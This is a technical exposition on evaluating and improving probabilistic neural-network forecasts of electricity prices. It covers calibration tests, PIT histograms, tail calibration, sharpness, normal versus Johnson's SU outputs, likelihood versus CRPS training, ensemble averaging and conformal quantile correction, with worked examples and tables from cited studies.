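
Misses can also cluster in time. When a day-ahead forecaster predicts tomorrow's 18:00 price, today's is already known, so a miss today should not make a miss tomorrow more likely if the forecasts are ideal. Christoffersen's test compares the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a hit. Suppose 11 of 55 misses come the day after another miss. The miss rate is then 20% after a miss and 9% after a hit, and the likelihood-ratio statistic for this difference is 5.7, again above 3.84. The total number of misses is exactly right, but the forecaster adapts too slowly when the market becomes volatile. This test should use one hour of the day at a time, since misses at 18:00 and 19:00 on the same day can be correlated even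 in ideal forecasts.

A regular cycle in volatility also makes this test unsuitable, as Clements and Taylor (2003) show in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, where they consider a regression-based test instead. Electricity prices have a strong weekly cycle. If a network's intervals were too narrow only on Mondays, the extra misses would be a week apart, and a test of successive days could easily fail to detect them. Calculating coverage separately for each weekday would reveal them.

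### Why a flat histogram is not enough

Gneiting and colleagues call the forecaster who sees each round's mean μ "ideal" and the one who always issues the long-run distribution "climatological". They included two more forecasters in that simulation. The unfocused forecaster sees μ but issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random. The other is named after Hamill, who gave a similar example in 2001. It issues a distribution with a centre half a unit too high, a centre half a unit too low, or a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1, each a third of the time.

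| Forecaster | 50% coverage | 90% coverage | 90% width | Mean log score | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

All four forecasters have essentially flat PIT histograms over 10,000 rounds. The climatological forecaster is calibrated but not sharp. Real electricity price forecasts can have the same weakness. Marcjasz and colleagues' naive benchmark takes the price from the day before or the week before and adds randomly drawn past errors. Its 50% intervals passed the Kupiec test in 21 of 24 hours and its 90% intervals in 23, more than any other method in the study. However, its CRPS was nearly three times that of the best network.

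The unfocused forecaster is wrong in every round, and its PIT is uniform only because the errors cancel. Let q be the forecast's quantile at level p, measured from μ, in a round with an upward shift. In a round with a downward shift, the whole forecast is one unit lower, so the same quantile is q − 1. The outcome falls below these quantiles with probabilities Φ(q) and Φ(q − 1), respectively. The average of these probabilities is the upward-shifted forecast's distribution function at q, which equals p by definition. The PIT of Hamill's forecaster is not exactly uniform, but its distribution is never more than 0.0032 from uniform, a gap that would take tens of thousands of outcomes to detect.

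A uniform PIT is the definition of *probabilistic calibration*. It guarantees correct coverage of every central interval, but only on average over all forecasts.

*Marginal calibration* instead requires the average forecast probability of an outcome at or below y to equal the frequency of such outcomes, for every threshold y. For example, the German price was above €300 in 40 hours of 2025, so a marginally calibrated network's hourly probabilities of exceeding €300 would have added up to about 40 over the year. The climatological forecaster meets this condition. The unfocused forecaster does not, because it gives an average probability of 5.7% to outcomes more than three units from zero, but only 3.4% of outcomes are that extreme.

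Marginal calibration does not guarantee a good forecast either. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who always gets the sign of μ wrong, predicting a high outcome when a low one is likely. The average forecast still matches the long-run distribution of outcomes, because positive and negative values of μ are equally common, but the 90% intervals cover only 54% of outcomes.

*Conditional calibration* requires the probabilities to be right within groups of forecasts. Its strictest usual version, auto-calibration, requires that whenever the forecaster issues a distribution F, the outcomes that follow have the distribution F:

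P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

Auto-calibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. Gneiting and Resin show that the reverse is false by constructing a forecaster who meets both weaker conditions but sometimes gives a 50% chance to a range that contains the outcome in 80% of those cases.

A network almost never issues exactly the same distribution twice, so nobody can check auto-calibration directly. The practical substitute is to check calibration within subgroups of forecasts. Grouping rounds by whether the distribution is shifted upwards exposes the unfocused forecaster, because 69% of outcomes fall below its median in those rounds, compared with 31% in the others. For a JSU network, the equivalent check is to draw separate PIT histograms for days with a strong predicted right skew and days with little skew or a left skew.

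Even auto-calibration does not make a forecast informative, since the climatological forecaster satisfies it.

### Calibration for extreme prices

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that a probabilistically calibrated forecast can still be miscalibrated for extreme outcomes. Scores do not solve this problem, because a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score almost as good as the true distribution's. Allen, Koh and colleagues therefore propose checking two properties of the forecasts above a high threshold t.

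The first property is occurrence, or how often outcomes exceed the threshold t. The analyst divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities 1 − F(t). A ratio above 1 means the forecasts gave extreme outcomes too little probability. For the unfocused forecaster, the ratio is 0.59 at a threshold of 3 and 0.43 at a threshold of 4, so it overstates the probability of extreme outcomes, especially at the higher threshold, even though its PIT is uniform.

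The other property is severity, or how far outcomes go beyond the threshold once they have passed it. For each outcome y above t, the analyst computes the excess PIT,

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which should again be uniform between 0 and 1. This does not repeat the mistake of selecting days by their outcome, because the formula also conditions the forecast on exceeding t. Suppose the 18:00 price is €250 and the threshold is €200. The excess PIT is 0.74 under the JSU forecast with δ = 1.5, but 0.99 under the normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation. One such price proves nothing. But if most excess PITs were close to 1, the forecast tails would be too light.

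Neither check is enough alone. A forecaster who halves the probability of every price above €200 passes the severity check but fails the occurrence check. One who predicts the right number of high prices on the wrong days can pass the occurrence check, but the excess PITs will cluster near 1.

Allen and colleagues define a forecast as tail calibrated if both properties hold in the limit as t approaches the highest possible outcome. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, define it at a fixed threshold, which is necessary with real data. The threshold must be low enough to leave enough outcomes above it but high enough to test the tail. Allen and colleagues suggest that it can vary between cases, so an electricity forecaster could use a high quantile for each hour and pool the results. The same checks work for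 very low prices after reversing the sign.

A more flexible model does not guarantee tail calibration. Wessel and colleagues tested simple parametric models, distributional networks and generative models on UK wind speeds, and none was tail calibrated.

### Comparing sharpness

Sharpness is easy to measure within one distribution family but harder to compare between families. The table shows three forecasts whose 90% intervals are all €100 wide. The two JSU distributions are the earlier fits to the 18:00 example.

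| Forecast | Standard deviation | 50% width | 90% width | 99% width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | €30 | €41 | €100 | €157 |
| JSU, δ = 1.5 | €34 | €35 | €100 | €202 |
| JSU, δ = 1 | €39 | €29 | €100 | €263 |

The normal forecast has the smallest standard deviation and variance, and the JSU with δ = 1 has the largest. The order is reversed for the width of the 50% interval, so variance is a poor measure of sharpness across families. Interval widths at several levels show where each forecast is narrower.

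The average interval width can mislead, because a good electricity forecast has narrow intervals on some days and wide ones on others. Two networks may have the same average width even if only one of them gives narrower intervals on calm days than on volatile ones. Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots of the widths, which they call a sharpness diagram.

Comparing sharpness requires, above all, that the forecasts have similar calibration. If errors are normal and the centre is right, 90% intervals that are one eighth too narrow cover only 85% of outcomes. Intervals 12% narrower than those of a well-calibrated competitor may therefore be entirely due to overconfidence. For this reason, Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, look at average width together with coverage.

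A wind-speed study by Gneiting and colleagues shows both difficulties. It compares three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts for a wind farm in the north-western United States. The persistence method adds its last 19 errors to the latest wind speed, the autoregressive method forecasts a normal distribution, and the regime-switching method also uses measurements from nearby sites. Widths are in metres per second.

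| Method | 50% coverage | 50% width | 90% coverage | 90% width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 2.63 | 89.2% | 7.51 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 2.74 | 90.4% | 6.55 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 2.20 | 88.4% | 5.31 |

Persistence has narrower 50% intervals than the autoregressive method but wider 90% intervals. The autoregressive method's 50% intervals cover too many outcomes, and its PIT histogram has a hump. Narrowing these intervals to the correct coverage would reduce their width to about 2.4, by a rough calculation that assumes normal errors, and persistence would no longer be sharper at that level. The regime-switching method's 90% intervals cover slightly too few outcomes. The same correction would widen them to about 5.6, and they would still be clearly the narrowest of the three.

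## What a wrong distributional shape does to calibration and sharpness

A normal distribution cannot reproduce skew or heavy tails, however long a network trains. A network with normal outputs is therefore misspecified if the true distribution of a price, given the inputs, is not normal. It can only approximate that distribution, and the approximation depends on the score that the network minimises.

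### The closest normal distribution

The expected log score of a forecast exceeds that of the true distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so minimising the expected score selects the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Kullback-Leibler aggregation and misspecified generalized linear models* (2009) recounts White's 1982 proof that maximum likelihood converges to this member under certain regularity conditions. The standard name for this member's parameters is "pseudo-true", as used in *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* (2026).

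The gradients given earlier imply that the expected log score of a normal forecast is smallest when μ is the true mean and σ² is the true variance. A normal network trained by maximum likelihood on enough data therefore gets the mean and variance right whatever the shape of the true distribution, but its quantiles can still be wrong.

The CRPS leads to a different compromise. The expected CRPS of a forecast F exceeds that of the true distribution G by ∫(F(x) − G(x))² dx, so the best normal is the one whose distribution function is closest to the true one in squared distance. Setting the slopes with respect to μ and σ to zero gives two conditions:

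E Φ((Y − μ)/σ) = 1/2

E φ((Y − μ)/σ) = 1/(2√π).

The first condition means that the average PIT is one half. The second replaces the likelihood condition that the squared standardised errors average 1. An error of ten standard deviations counts four times as much as an error of five in the likelihood condition, but nearly the same in the CRPS condition, because φ is almost zero at both. Extreme prices therefore widen a normal forecast much less under CRPS training than under likelihood training.

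### A heavy-tailed example

Suppose the true distribution is the symmetric JSU with δ = 1.5 and variance 1. The normal fitted by maximum likelihood then has a standard deviation of 1. The normal fitted by minimizing CRPS has a standard deviation of 0.87, found by solving the second CRPS condition numerically. The table shows the widths and true coverage of both normals' central intervals.

| Interval | True width | Likelihood normal: width | Coverage | CRPS normal: width | Coverage |
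|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.35 | 58.5% | 1.18 | 52.8% |
| 90% | 3.14 | 3.29 | 91.1% | 2.87 | 87.6% |
| 99% | 6.37 | 5.15 | 97.8% | 4.50 | 96.4% |

The normal fitted by likelihood covers too much in the middle and too little in the tails, but an analyst who checked only the 90% interval would probably call it well calibrated. Coverage for the normal fitted by CRPS is much better in the middle but worse in the tails, and is correct at about the 77% level.

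The PIT histograms also look different from those of forecasts that are only too wide or too narrow. With 20 bins, each bin should hold 5% of outcomes. For the likelihood normal, the outermost bins hold 4.5% each, their neighbours 3.5% each, and the two middle bins 6.3% each. For the CRPS normal, these shares are 6.2%, 4.1% and 5.5%. Both histograms are shaped like a W. With only ten bins, the likelihood normal's histogram has a single hump, which usually means the forecasts are too wide, but narrowing them would make the 99% interval worse.

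The expected log score is 0.05 nats worse for the likelihood normal than for the true distribution, and 0.07 nats worse for the CRPS normal (a nat is the unit of the log score with natural logarithms). The expected CRPS is only 0.6% worse for the likelihood normal and 0.1% worse for the CRPS normal. But a forecast with a nearly perfect CRPS can still have a poor tail, as the CRPS normal's expected pinball loss at the 99% quantile is 11% above the minimum, compared with 2.6% for the likelihood normal.

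*Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in electricity load forecasts. It compared two normal forecasts with CRPS values of 285 and 281 megawatts, a difference of only 1.2%. At the 1% quantile, the better forecast's loss was 14% lower.

A misspecified model may also score best when it is miscalibrated. Wessel and colleagues simulated 100,000 outcomes and looked for the best weighted average of two imperfect forecasts. One was an unfocused forecaster, whose PIT is uniform. The other had the correct distribution above the centre but twice the correct spread below it, so it was calibrated for high outcomes. The two forecasts had log scores of 1.53 and 1.58 alone. The best combination scored 1.52, with a weight of 0.72 on the unfocused forecaster, but it was miscalibrated both overall and in the upper tail.

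### A skewed example

Skew makes a single coverage figure even less informative. Suppose outcomes follow a JSU with γ = −1 and δ = 1.5, which is less skewed than the 18:00 forecast, and the forecast is a normal with the same mean and variance. The normal's 90% interval covers 92.7% of outcomes, so it seems slightly too wide. But 1.4% of outcomes fall below the interval and 5.9% fall above it, when 5% should fall on each side. The normal's 99% quantile is exceeded by 2.8% of outcomes, nearly three times the expected 1%.

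Over 554 days, an expected 8 prices would fall below this forecaster's interval and 33 above it, instead of about 28 on each side. The total of 41 misses is just under the minimum of 43 needed to pass the Kupiec test, so the test would often reject the interval for being too wide. Narrowing it by 12% would bring coverage to almost exactly 90%, but 7.4% of prices would then be above the interval and 2.6% below it. This would make the upper end less reliable, and no symmetric change of width can correct the imbalance.

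For the 18:00 forecast, the normal with the same mean and standard deviation puts the 5% and 95% quantiles at €72 and €183 instead of €90 and €190. About 0.3% of prices would fall below €72 and about 6% above €183, instead of the intended 5% on each side. A trader relying on the lower quantile would therefore prepare for prices that almost never occur.

With right-skewed outcomes, CRPS training would also move the centre of the normal, μ, from the mean towards the median. More than half of the outcomes are below the mean, and a normal fitted by maximum likelihood has an average PIT below one half. Lowering μ raises the average PIT to one half, as the CRPS condition requires. The forecast is still symmetric, so it cannot match both tails.

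### Likelihood or CRPS

In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) compared fitting by likelihood with fitting by CRPS on real data. They corrected temperature forecasts for 11 sites in central Europe, from 6 to 96 hours ahead. Their models were regressions, not neural networks, but they also output the parameters of a distribution. They used both methods to fit the normal, the slightly heavier-tailed logistic and Student's t distributions.

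At an Alpine site, the normal forecasts fitted by CRPS were sharper at every lead time than those fitted by likelihood. For some lead times, the 90% intervals of the likelihood fit covered too many outcomes and those of the CRPS fit too few. The PIT histogram for the 24-hour forecasts had a hump in the middle for the likelihood fit and a W shape for the CRPS fit, much as in the example above. With Student's t, the two fits were almost identical and the histogram was nearly flat.

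Across 311 combinations of site and lead time, Student's t had a better log score than the normal in 97% of cases when fitted by likelihood and in 93% when fitted by CRPS. For the 18-hour forecasts from all sites together, however, Student's t had tails that were too heavy, and the logistic distribution was better calibrated.

A simulation in the same study confirmed the explanation. Gebetsberger and his co-authors drew 5,000 outcomes from logistic distributions and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. When they wrongly assumed a normal distribution, maximizing likelihood gave wider forecasts than minimizing the CRPS. When they assumed the correct logistic distribution, both methods recovered the true coefficients on average, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less. When they fitted a logistic distribution to normal data, the PIT histogram was M-shaped, a sign that the forecast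 tails were too heavy.

This suggests checking a normal network's distributional shape by training it once by likelihood and once by CRPS and comparing the predicted standard deviations. If the shape is right, they should be about equal. If the true distribution is a symmetric JSU, CRPS training should give standard deviations that are 13% smaller with δ = 1.5 and about 3% smaller with δ = 3. Since networks also differ between training runs, confirming a 3% gap would take several runs.

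*Scoring rule nets* warns that likelihood training can overestimate variance unacceptably, mainly when a model forecasts several quantities together. A forecast can appear to overestimate variance even when its variance is right, as the 50% interval of the normal distribution fitted by likelihood shows in the heavy-tailed example.

### Forecasts that are too wide or too narrow

The two scores also penalise errors in width differently, even when the family is right. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that a forecast too wide by some factor always has a worse expected CRPS than one too narrow by the same factor. If the truth is a standard normal, doubling the forecast's standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 0.092, while halving the standard deviation raises it by 0.046.

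The squared distance between two distribution functions stays the same if the forecast and the truth swap places, and it doubles if all values double. A forecast with twice the true spread is therefore as far from the truth as a forecast with half the true spread would be if every value were twice as large. So the penalty for doubling the spread is exactly twice the penalty for halving it. This holds for any shape, including every JSU.

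For the normal, the log score has the opposite asymmetry. It penalizes half the correct standard deviation by 0.81 nats and twice by 0.32. Buchweitz and his co-authors proved the same direction for several other families, but it doesn't hold for every family. The two penalties are equal for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The JSU with δ = 1.5 lies between the normal and the Cauchy, with penalties of 0.34 nats for half the correct scale and 0.23 for twice.

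These asymmetries can change rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues compared ten leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths in US states. The four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. The ranking of a normal and a JSU network may likewise reverse when the score changes, especially if one of them tends to produce overconfident forecasts.

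The choice of score also matters if the market may change after training. Suppose tomorrow's standard deviation is equally likely to be half or twice the value estimated from the training data. The normal forecast with the best expected log score then has a standard deviation 1.46 times that value, while the one with the best expected CRPS has a standard deviation only 1.15 times that value. Buchweitz and colleagues call deliberately adjusting a forecast in this way hedging, and they show that proper scores do not rule it out when the forecaster's model may be wrong.

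A normal distribution does not forecast a heavy-tailed price well, whether it is trained on CRPS or likelihood. The CRPS-trained normal is better if the user mostly needs the 50% interval, and the likelihood-trained one is better if the user needs the 99% quantile. If the distribution family is right, likelihood uses the data more efficiently. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) describes the general trade-off, in which other proper scores may lose efficiency but gain robustness.

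### Heavy-tailed prices and heavy-tailed errors

These examples concern the distribution of a price given the inputs, not the histogram of all prices, which can have heavy tails even if every day's distribution is normal. Suppose prices are normally distributed around a correct forecast, with a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 3 on tense days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Across all days, the average fourth power of the error is 3 × (1 + 81)/2 = 123, and the variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The kurtosis of the errors is therefore 123/25 = 4.92, well above the value of 3 for a normal distribution.

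A heavy-tailed distribution fitted to the pooled errors would be the same every day, so its 90% interval would cover almost every price on calm days but only 80% of prices on tense days. A network that outputs normal distributions and can distinguish tense days from calm ones would do better.

If the inputs do not distinguish volatile days from calm ones, the correct forecast is the distribution pooled over both, including its heavy tails. Adding a good predictor of volatility can make those tails unnecessary.

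*Online Distributional Regression* (2024) provides evidence of this from German prices in 2019 and 2020, using regression models instead of neural networks. The table shows the CRPS, in euros per megawatt-hour, for models that select their inputs with an L1 penalty.

| What varies with the inputs | Normal | JSU |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | 3.230 | 2.958 |
| Location and scale | 2.898 | 2.848 |

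The JSU improves the CRPS over the normal model by 0.27 when the scale is constant, but by only 0.05 when the scale varies. More than four fifths of the JSU's apparent benefit disappears when the normal model can use different scales for calm and volatile hours.

The standardised errors (y − μ)/σ of a trained normal network on new days are a better test of the normal shape than the raw-price histograms of Marcjasz and colleagues. If the normal shape is right and the network predicts the mean and standard deviation well, these errors follow a standard normal distribution. The PIT of a normal forecast contains the same information, since it is Φ of the standardised error.

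Even this test can mislead if the predicted widths are wrong. Suppose every price is normally distributed, but the predicted standard deviation is 25% too large on half the days and 20% too small on the others. The standardised errors then have a kurtosis of 3.53, the same as a JSU with δ = 3. A JSU output might improve the average score by allowing for this uncertainty about the scale, but a network that predicted the scale better would improve it more. Grouping days by predicted width helps to distinguish a wrong scale from a wrong shape. A wrong scale gives some groups too much coverage and others too little, while a wrong shape gives every group the same W-shaped histogram.

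### The cost of two more parameters

A JSU can remove the errors in these examples only if there is enough data to estimate its shape. In large samples, estimating one constant parameter from n independent prices raises the expected log score on new prices by about 1/(2n). If the skew and the tail weight each depend on q coefficients, estimating them raises the expected score by about q/n.

In the heavy-tailed example, the JSU can gain at most 0.05 nats over the normal. With 1,165 training days for a given hour, that gain disappears when each shape parameter has about 58 coefficients. If the true δ is 3, the possible gain is only 0.004 nats, and it disappears at about four coefficients per shape parameter. A slightly heavy tail may therefore not be worth modelling in detail, although these figures apply to unpenalised regressions, and early stopping and shared hidden layers change them for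 a network.

Errors are larger for extreme quantiles. Suppose a forecaster has n comparable prices from the JSU with δ = 1.5 and wants the 99% quantile. The fitted normal puts it 0.33 standard deviations too low, however large n is, with a standard error of about 3.0/√n in the same units. A fitted JSU has no such bias in large samples, but its standard error is about 5.4/√n. With fewer than roughly 180 prices, the normal is therefore more accurate on average, despite its wrong shape. With 180 prices and a standard deviation of €34, both would typically miss by about €14. A forecaster who has seen only a few dozen similar evenings has far fewer than 180 prices, so the normal would do better on average unless the network can also learn the shape of the tail from other days.

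The German regressions show how poor the forecasts can be without a penalty. The table gives results for the JSU as more of its parameters depend on the inputs. RMSE is the root mean squared error of the forecast mean.

| Parameters that vary | Penalty | RMSE | CRPS | Log score | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, scale | none | 7.10 | 2.885 | 2.966 | 43.5% |
| Location, scale, skew | none | 14.98 | 3.024 | 2.973 | 41.9% |
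| All four | none | 8,584 | 4.217 | 2.979 | 41.9% |
| All four | L1 | 6.97 | 2.821 | 2.940 | 43.1% |

Each parameter had at least 48 terms, so letting the skew and tail weight vary added about a hundred coefficients or more. The RMSE of 8,584 is consistent with the tail weight δ becoming very small for a few hours and the JSU mean becoming extremely large. The log score hardly changed, so an analyst who checked only that score would have missed the failure.

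In *Online Distributional Regression*, the full JSU with the L1 penalty had the best CRPS and log score of all the repeatedly refitted models. But its 50% intervals covered only 43.1% of prices, compared with 47.3% for the penalised normal with a varying scale, so it was more overconfident about the middle of the distribution. A plausible reason is that a more flexible model fits its training prices more closely and underestimates the errors on new days.

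Keeping the shape constant is not always safer. On Spanish prices, Ciarreta and colleagues found that a JSU with constant shape parameters had an average pinball loss of 3.53 at the 1% quantile, compared with 1.87 for the normal. When all four parameters varied, the loss fell to 1.13. The loss for the constant shape has a reported standard deviation of 2.35, against 0.04 for the normal, so a few very bad forecasts probably account for much of the difference. Unstable fitting may have caused those forecasts more than the constant shape itself did.

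Networks that output a two-parameter distribution can also have unstable tails. Wessel and colleagues trained the same wind-speed network 100 times with different random starting weights, using a normal distribution cut off at zero as its output. The 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and similar PIT distributions, but some were reasonably well calibrated for extreme winds and others were badly miscalibrated. A JSU network outputs two more parameters that affect the tail, so a researcher who trains only one network per distribution could easily mistake a random difference for an effect of the distribution.

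## Improving calibration and sharpness after or during training

A single trained network can have badly calibrated tails by chance, so forecasters usually train several and average their forecasts. They can also correct the averaged quantiles using recent forecast errors, or change the training loss to give calibration or sharpness more weight.

### Averaging several networks

Suppose one network forecasts N(−1, 1), a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and another forecasts N(1, 1). Probability averaging takes the average of the two distribution functions at every price. This gives a mixture, which is the same as tossing a coin to pick a forecast and then drawing from it. The mixture has variance 2, with 1 coming from the variance within each forecast and 1 from the distance between their means.

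Quantile averaging takes the mean of the two forecasts' quantiles at each probability level. These quantiles are −1 + z and 1 + z, where z is the standard normal quantile, so their mean is z and the combined forecast is N(0, 1). Its 90% interval is 3.29 wide, compared with 4.57 for the mixture. If the centres were much further apart, the mixture would have two peaks, but the quantile average would still have one.

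Probability averaging makes calibrated forecasts too wide. Let σ² be the variance that each network forecasts, and let D be the average squared distance between the networks' centres and their common mean. If the networks are calibrated, the squared error of each averages σ². Averaging the centres cancels some of the errors, so the squared error of the combined centre averages only σ² − D. But probability averaging produces a mixture with variance σ² + D, which is too large by 2D. Quantile averaging leaves the variance at σ², which is too large by D.

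The table shows the approximate coverage of 90% intervals from two normal networks. Both networks forecast a standard deviation of €10, and their centres are typically €8 apart.

| True root mean squared error of each network | Single network | Quantile average | Probability average |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10.0, as forecast | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| €11.5, larger than forecast | 85% | 87% | 90% |

Probability averaging helps when the individual networks are overconfident by about as much as the averaging widens their forecasts, so whether it works better than quantile averaging depends on the networks. Marcjasz and colleagues got much better coverage from quantile averaging with both normal and Johnson's SU outputs.

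The quantile average of several normal distributions is a normal distribution with their average mean and average standard deviation, so one can combine normal networks by averaging these two parameters, as Baran and Mihalina do. The quantile average of several JSU distributions is a JSU if they all have the same δ, because the terms in e^(z/δ) and e^(−z/δ) then combine into a single sinh. If their δ values differ, the average is generally not a JSU and its density has no simple formula.

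Averaging the four JSU parameters instead of the quantiles keeps the forecast in the JSU family but gives a different distribution. The two JSU fits to the 18:00 forecast, with δ = 1.5 and δ = 1, have 99% quantiles of €249 and €271. Quantile averaging gives €260, and parameter averaging gives €256. Both fits have a 5% quantile of €90, but parameter averaging moves it to about €91.

### Correcting quantiles with past errors

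Averaging does not guarantee correct coverage. Conformal prediction comes closer to a guarantee by moving the ends of an interval according to the size of past errors. To illustrate the version for quantiles, suppose today's 80% interval for 18:00 runs from €95 to €168, and the forecaster has kept the intervals and prices for the last 19 days.

1. For each past day, calculate the upper error (the price minus the upper end) and the lower error (the lower end minus the price). A positive error means that the price was outside the interval on that side.
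2. Sort the upper errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α/2), rounded up, where n is the number of days and 1 − α is the nominal coverage. Here the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, which is the second-largest error.
3. Add this error to today's upper end. If the largest upper errors were €12, €7 and €3, the upper end rises by €7 to €175.
4. Do the same with the lower errors, but subtract the result from the lower end. If the largest were €1, −€4 and −€6, the lower end rises by €4 to €99.

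The corrected interval is €3 wider than the original and is shifted upward. The method works if the days are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Today's upper error is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks among itself and the 19 past errors. It exceeds the second-largest past error only if it takes one of the top two ranks, a 10% chance. This holds for any distribution of prices, even if the network uses the wrong family of distributions.

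Correcting each end of the interval separately can also fix an imbalance between the tails. In the previous section's skewed example, 5.9% of outcomes were above the normal's 90% interval and 1.4% were below it. With many past errors and a constant standard deviation, the correction would raise the upper end by 0.15 standard deviations and the lower end by 0.40. Then 5% of outcomes would fall above the interval and 5% below it, and the interval would be 8% narrower.

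The correction is much less dependable for extreme quantiles. With 182 past days, the correction to the 99% quantile is the largest error in the window. The upper end of a 99% interval would need the 183rd smallest error, but there are only 182. Even at the 90% quantile, the true miss rate after correction depends on which days are in the window, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points around the intended 10%.

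### Adjusting to a drifting market

Electricity prices are not exchangeable. *conformalForecast* (2026), which presents an R package for conformal prediction in time series, lists serial dependence and distribution shifts among the reasons the standard conformal guarantee can fail. A rolling window of recent errors helps, but after a shift it takes time to fill with errors from the new conditions.

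An online correction changes after every outcome. For one end of the interval, the correction c follows the rule

c_(t+1) = c_t + η(m_t − α/2) + r_t(M_t).

Here m_t is 1 if day t's price was beyond that end and 0 otherwise, and M_t is the number of such misses so far minus the number expected. For an 80% interval with η = €2, the first adjustment raises the correction by €1.80 after a miss and lowers it by €0.20 after a hit. These changes balance if one day in ten is a miss. The second adjustment, r_t, is near zero when the total number of misses is about right and grows steeply otherwise. Brusaferri and colleagues use this rule, but their printed formula counts hits instead of misses, which would make the correction grow without limit.

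With their settings, a single miss raises the correction by less than 0.01 through η, while five excess misses over 182 days make r_t about 1.2, so almost all of the adaptation comes from the accumulated misses.

In the long run, the miss rate approaches its target no matter how the market drifts. But the rule reacts only after misses have happened, so the intervals will still be too narrow at the start of a volatile spell and may stay too wide for a while after it ends.

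### Does correction remove the differences between families?

Brusaferri and colleagues tested both corrections on normal, JSU and Student's t networks, and on a quantile network, which outputs the deciles directly and assumes no distribution family. Each forecast averaged the quantiles of four networks that started from different random weights and were retrained daily. The corrections for each hour used the previous 182 days. The test covered 554 days in Germany and one year in six Italian price zones, starting at the end of August 2018.

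Each cell in the table shows the percentage of prices inside the 80% intervals without correction, with the rolling-window correction and with the online correction, in that order.

| Market | Normal | JSU | Student's t | Quantile network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 78 / 79 / 81 | 74 / 77 / 80 | 75 / 78 / 80 | 75 / 78 / 80 |
| North | 84 / 82 / 81 | 77 / 79 / 80 | 79 / 79 / 80 | 73 / 77 / 80 |
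| Centre-North | 85 / 82 / 81 | 78 / 78 / 79 | 79 / 79 / 79 | 75 / 77 / 78 |
| Centre-South | 83 / 81 / 81 | 77 / 76 / 78 | 78 / 78 / 79 | 75 / 77 / 78 |
| South | 81 / 80 / 79 | 75 / 76 / 78 | 74 / 76 / 77 | 74 / 76 / 78 |
| Sardinia | 83 / 80 / 80 | 76 / 77 / 78 | 77 / 78 / 78 | 71 / 75 / 78 |
| Sicily | 70 / 75 / 79 | 72 / 76 / 78 | 71 / 76 / 77 | 75 / 77 / 78 |

The four methods differed by 4 to 12 percentage points within a market before the online correction and by at most 3 afterward.

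Brusaferri and colleagues plot the Kupiec test for each hour instead of counting passes, and they report that correction improved hourly reliability for both distributional and quantile networks. Over 554 days, an 80% interval passes the test if it covers between 76.7% and 83.2% of prices. The German JSU network's average coverage was below this range before correction, just inside it with the rolling window, and in the middle of it with the online rule. Individual hours can still fail the test when the average is within this range.

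The normal network looked well calibrated in Germany from the start. Its 80% intervals covered 78% of prices, and its 60%, 40% and 20% intervals matched their nominal coverage. Two errors may have cancelled, since a normal distribution fitted by likelihood to heavy-tailed prices is too wide in the middle, while overfitting and market drift make forecasts too narrow. The normal's 80% intervals were too wide in five of the six Italian zones, which fits this explanation.

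The scores follow a different pattern from the coverage. This table gives the average pinball loss over the deciles, in euros per megawatt-hour, without correction and with the online correction. Scores with the rolling-window correction were within 0.5% of those with the online correction.

| Market | Normal | JSU | Student's t | Quantile network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.489 / 1.480 | 1.467 / 1.450 | 1.473 / 1.456 | 1.474 / 1.459 |
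| North | 1.855 / 1.850 | 1.823 / 1.822 | 1.809 / 1.804 | 1.806 / 1.803 |
| Centre-North | 2.007 / 1.981 | 1.925 / 1.913 | 1.952 / 1.935 | 1.927 / 1.918 |
| Centre-South | 2.050 / 2.028 | 1.977 / 1.962 | 1.990 / 1.970 | 1.976 / 1.964 |
| South | 2.209 / 2.185 | 2.164 / 2.136 | 2.178 / 2.150 | 2.130 / 2.109 |
| Sardinia | 2.282 / 2.267 | 2.262 / 2.254 | 2.234 / 2.221 | 2.275 / 2.251 |
| Sicily | 4.646 / 4.584 | 4.396 / 4.348 | 4.428 / 4.360 | 4.341 / 4.302 |

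Correction improved every score, though never by much more than 1.5%. The JSU's loss was on average 2.7% below the normal's before correction and 2.6% below it afterwards, so the gap hardly changed. The normal network had the highest loss of the four in every market, both before and after correction. Among the corrected forecasts, the JSU had the lowest loss in three markets, the quantile network in three and Student's t in one.

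So correction removes almost all of the differences in coverage but not the differences in accuracy. One reason is that the families' forecasts also have different centres. After the online correction, the mean absolute error of the JSU median was still 1.2% lower than the normal's in Germany and 4% lower in Centre-North Italy. A correction that moves the interval's ends by nearly the same amount every day cannot fix a centre that is too high on some days and too low on others.

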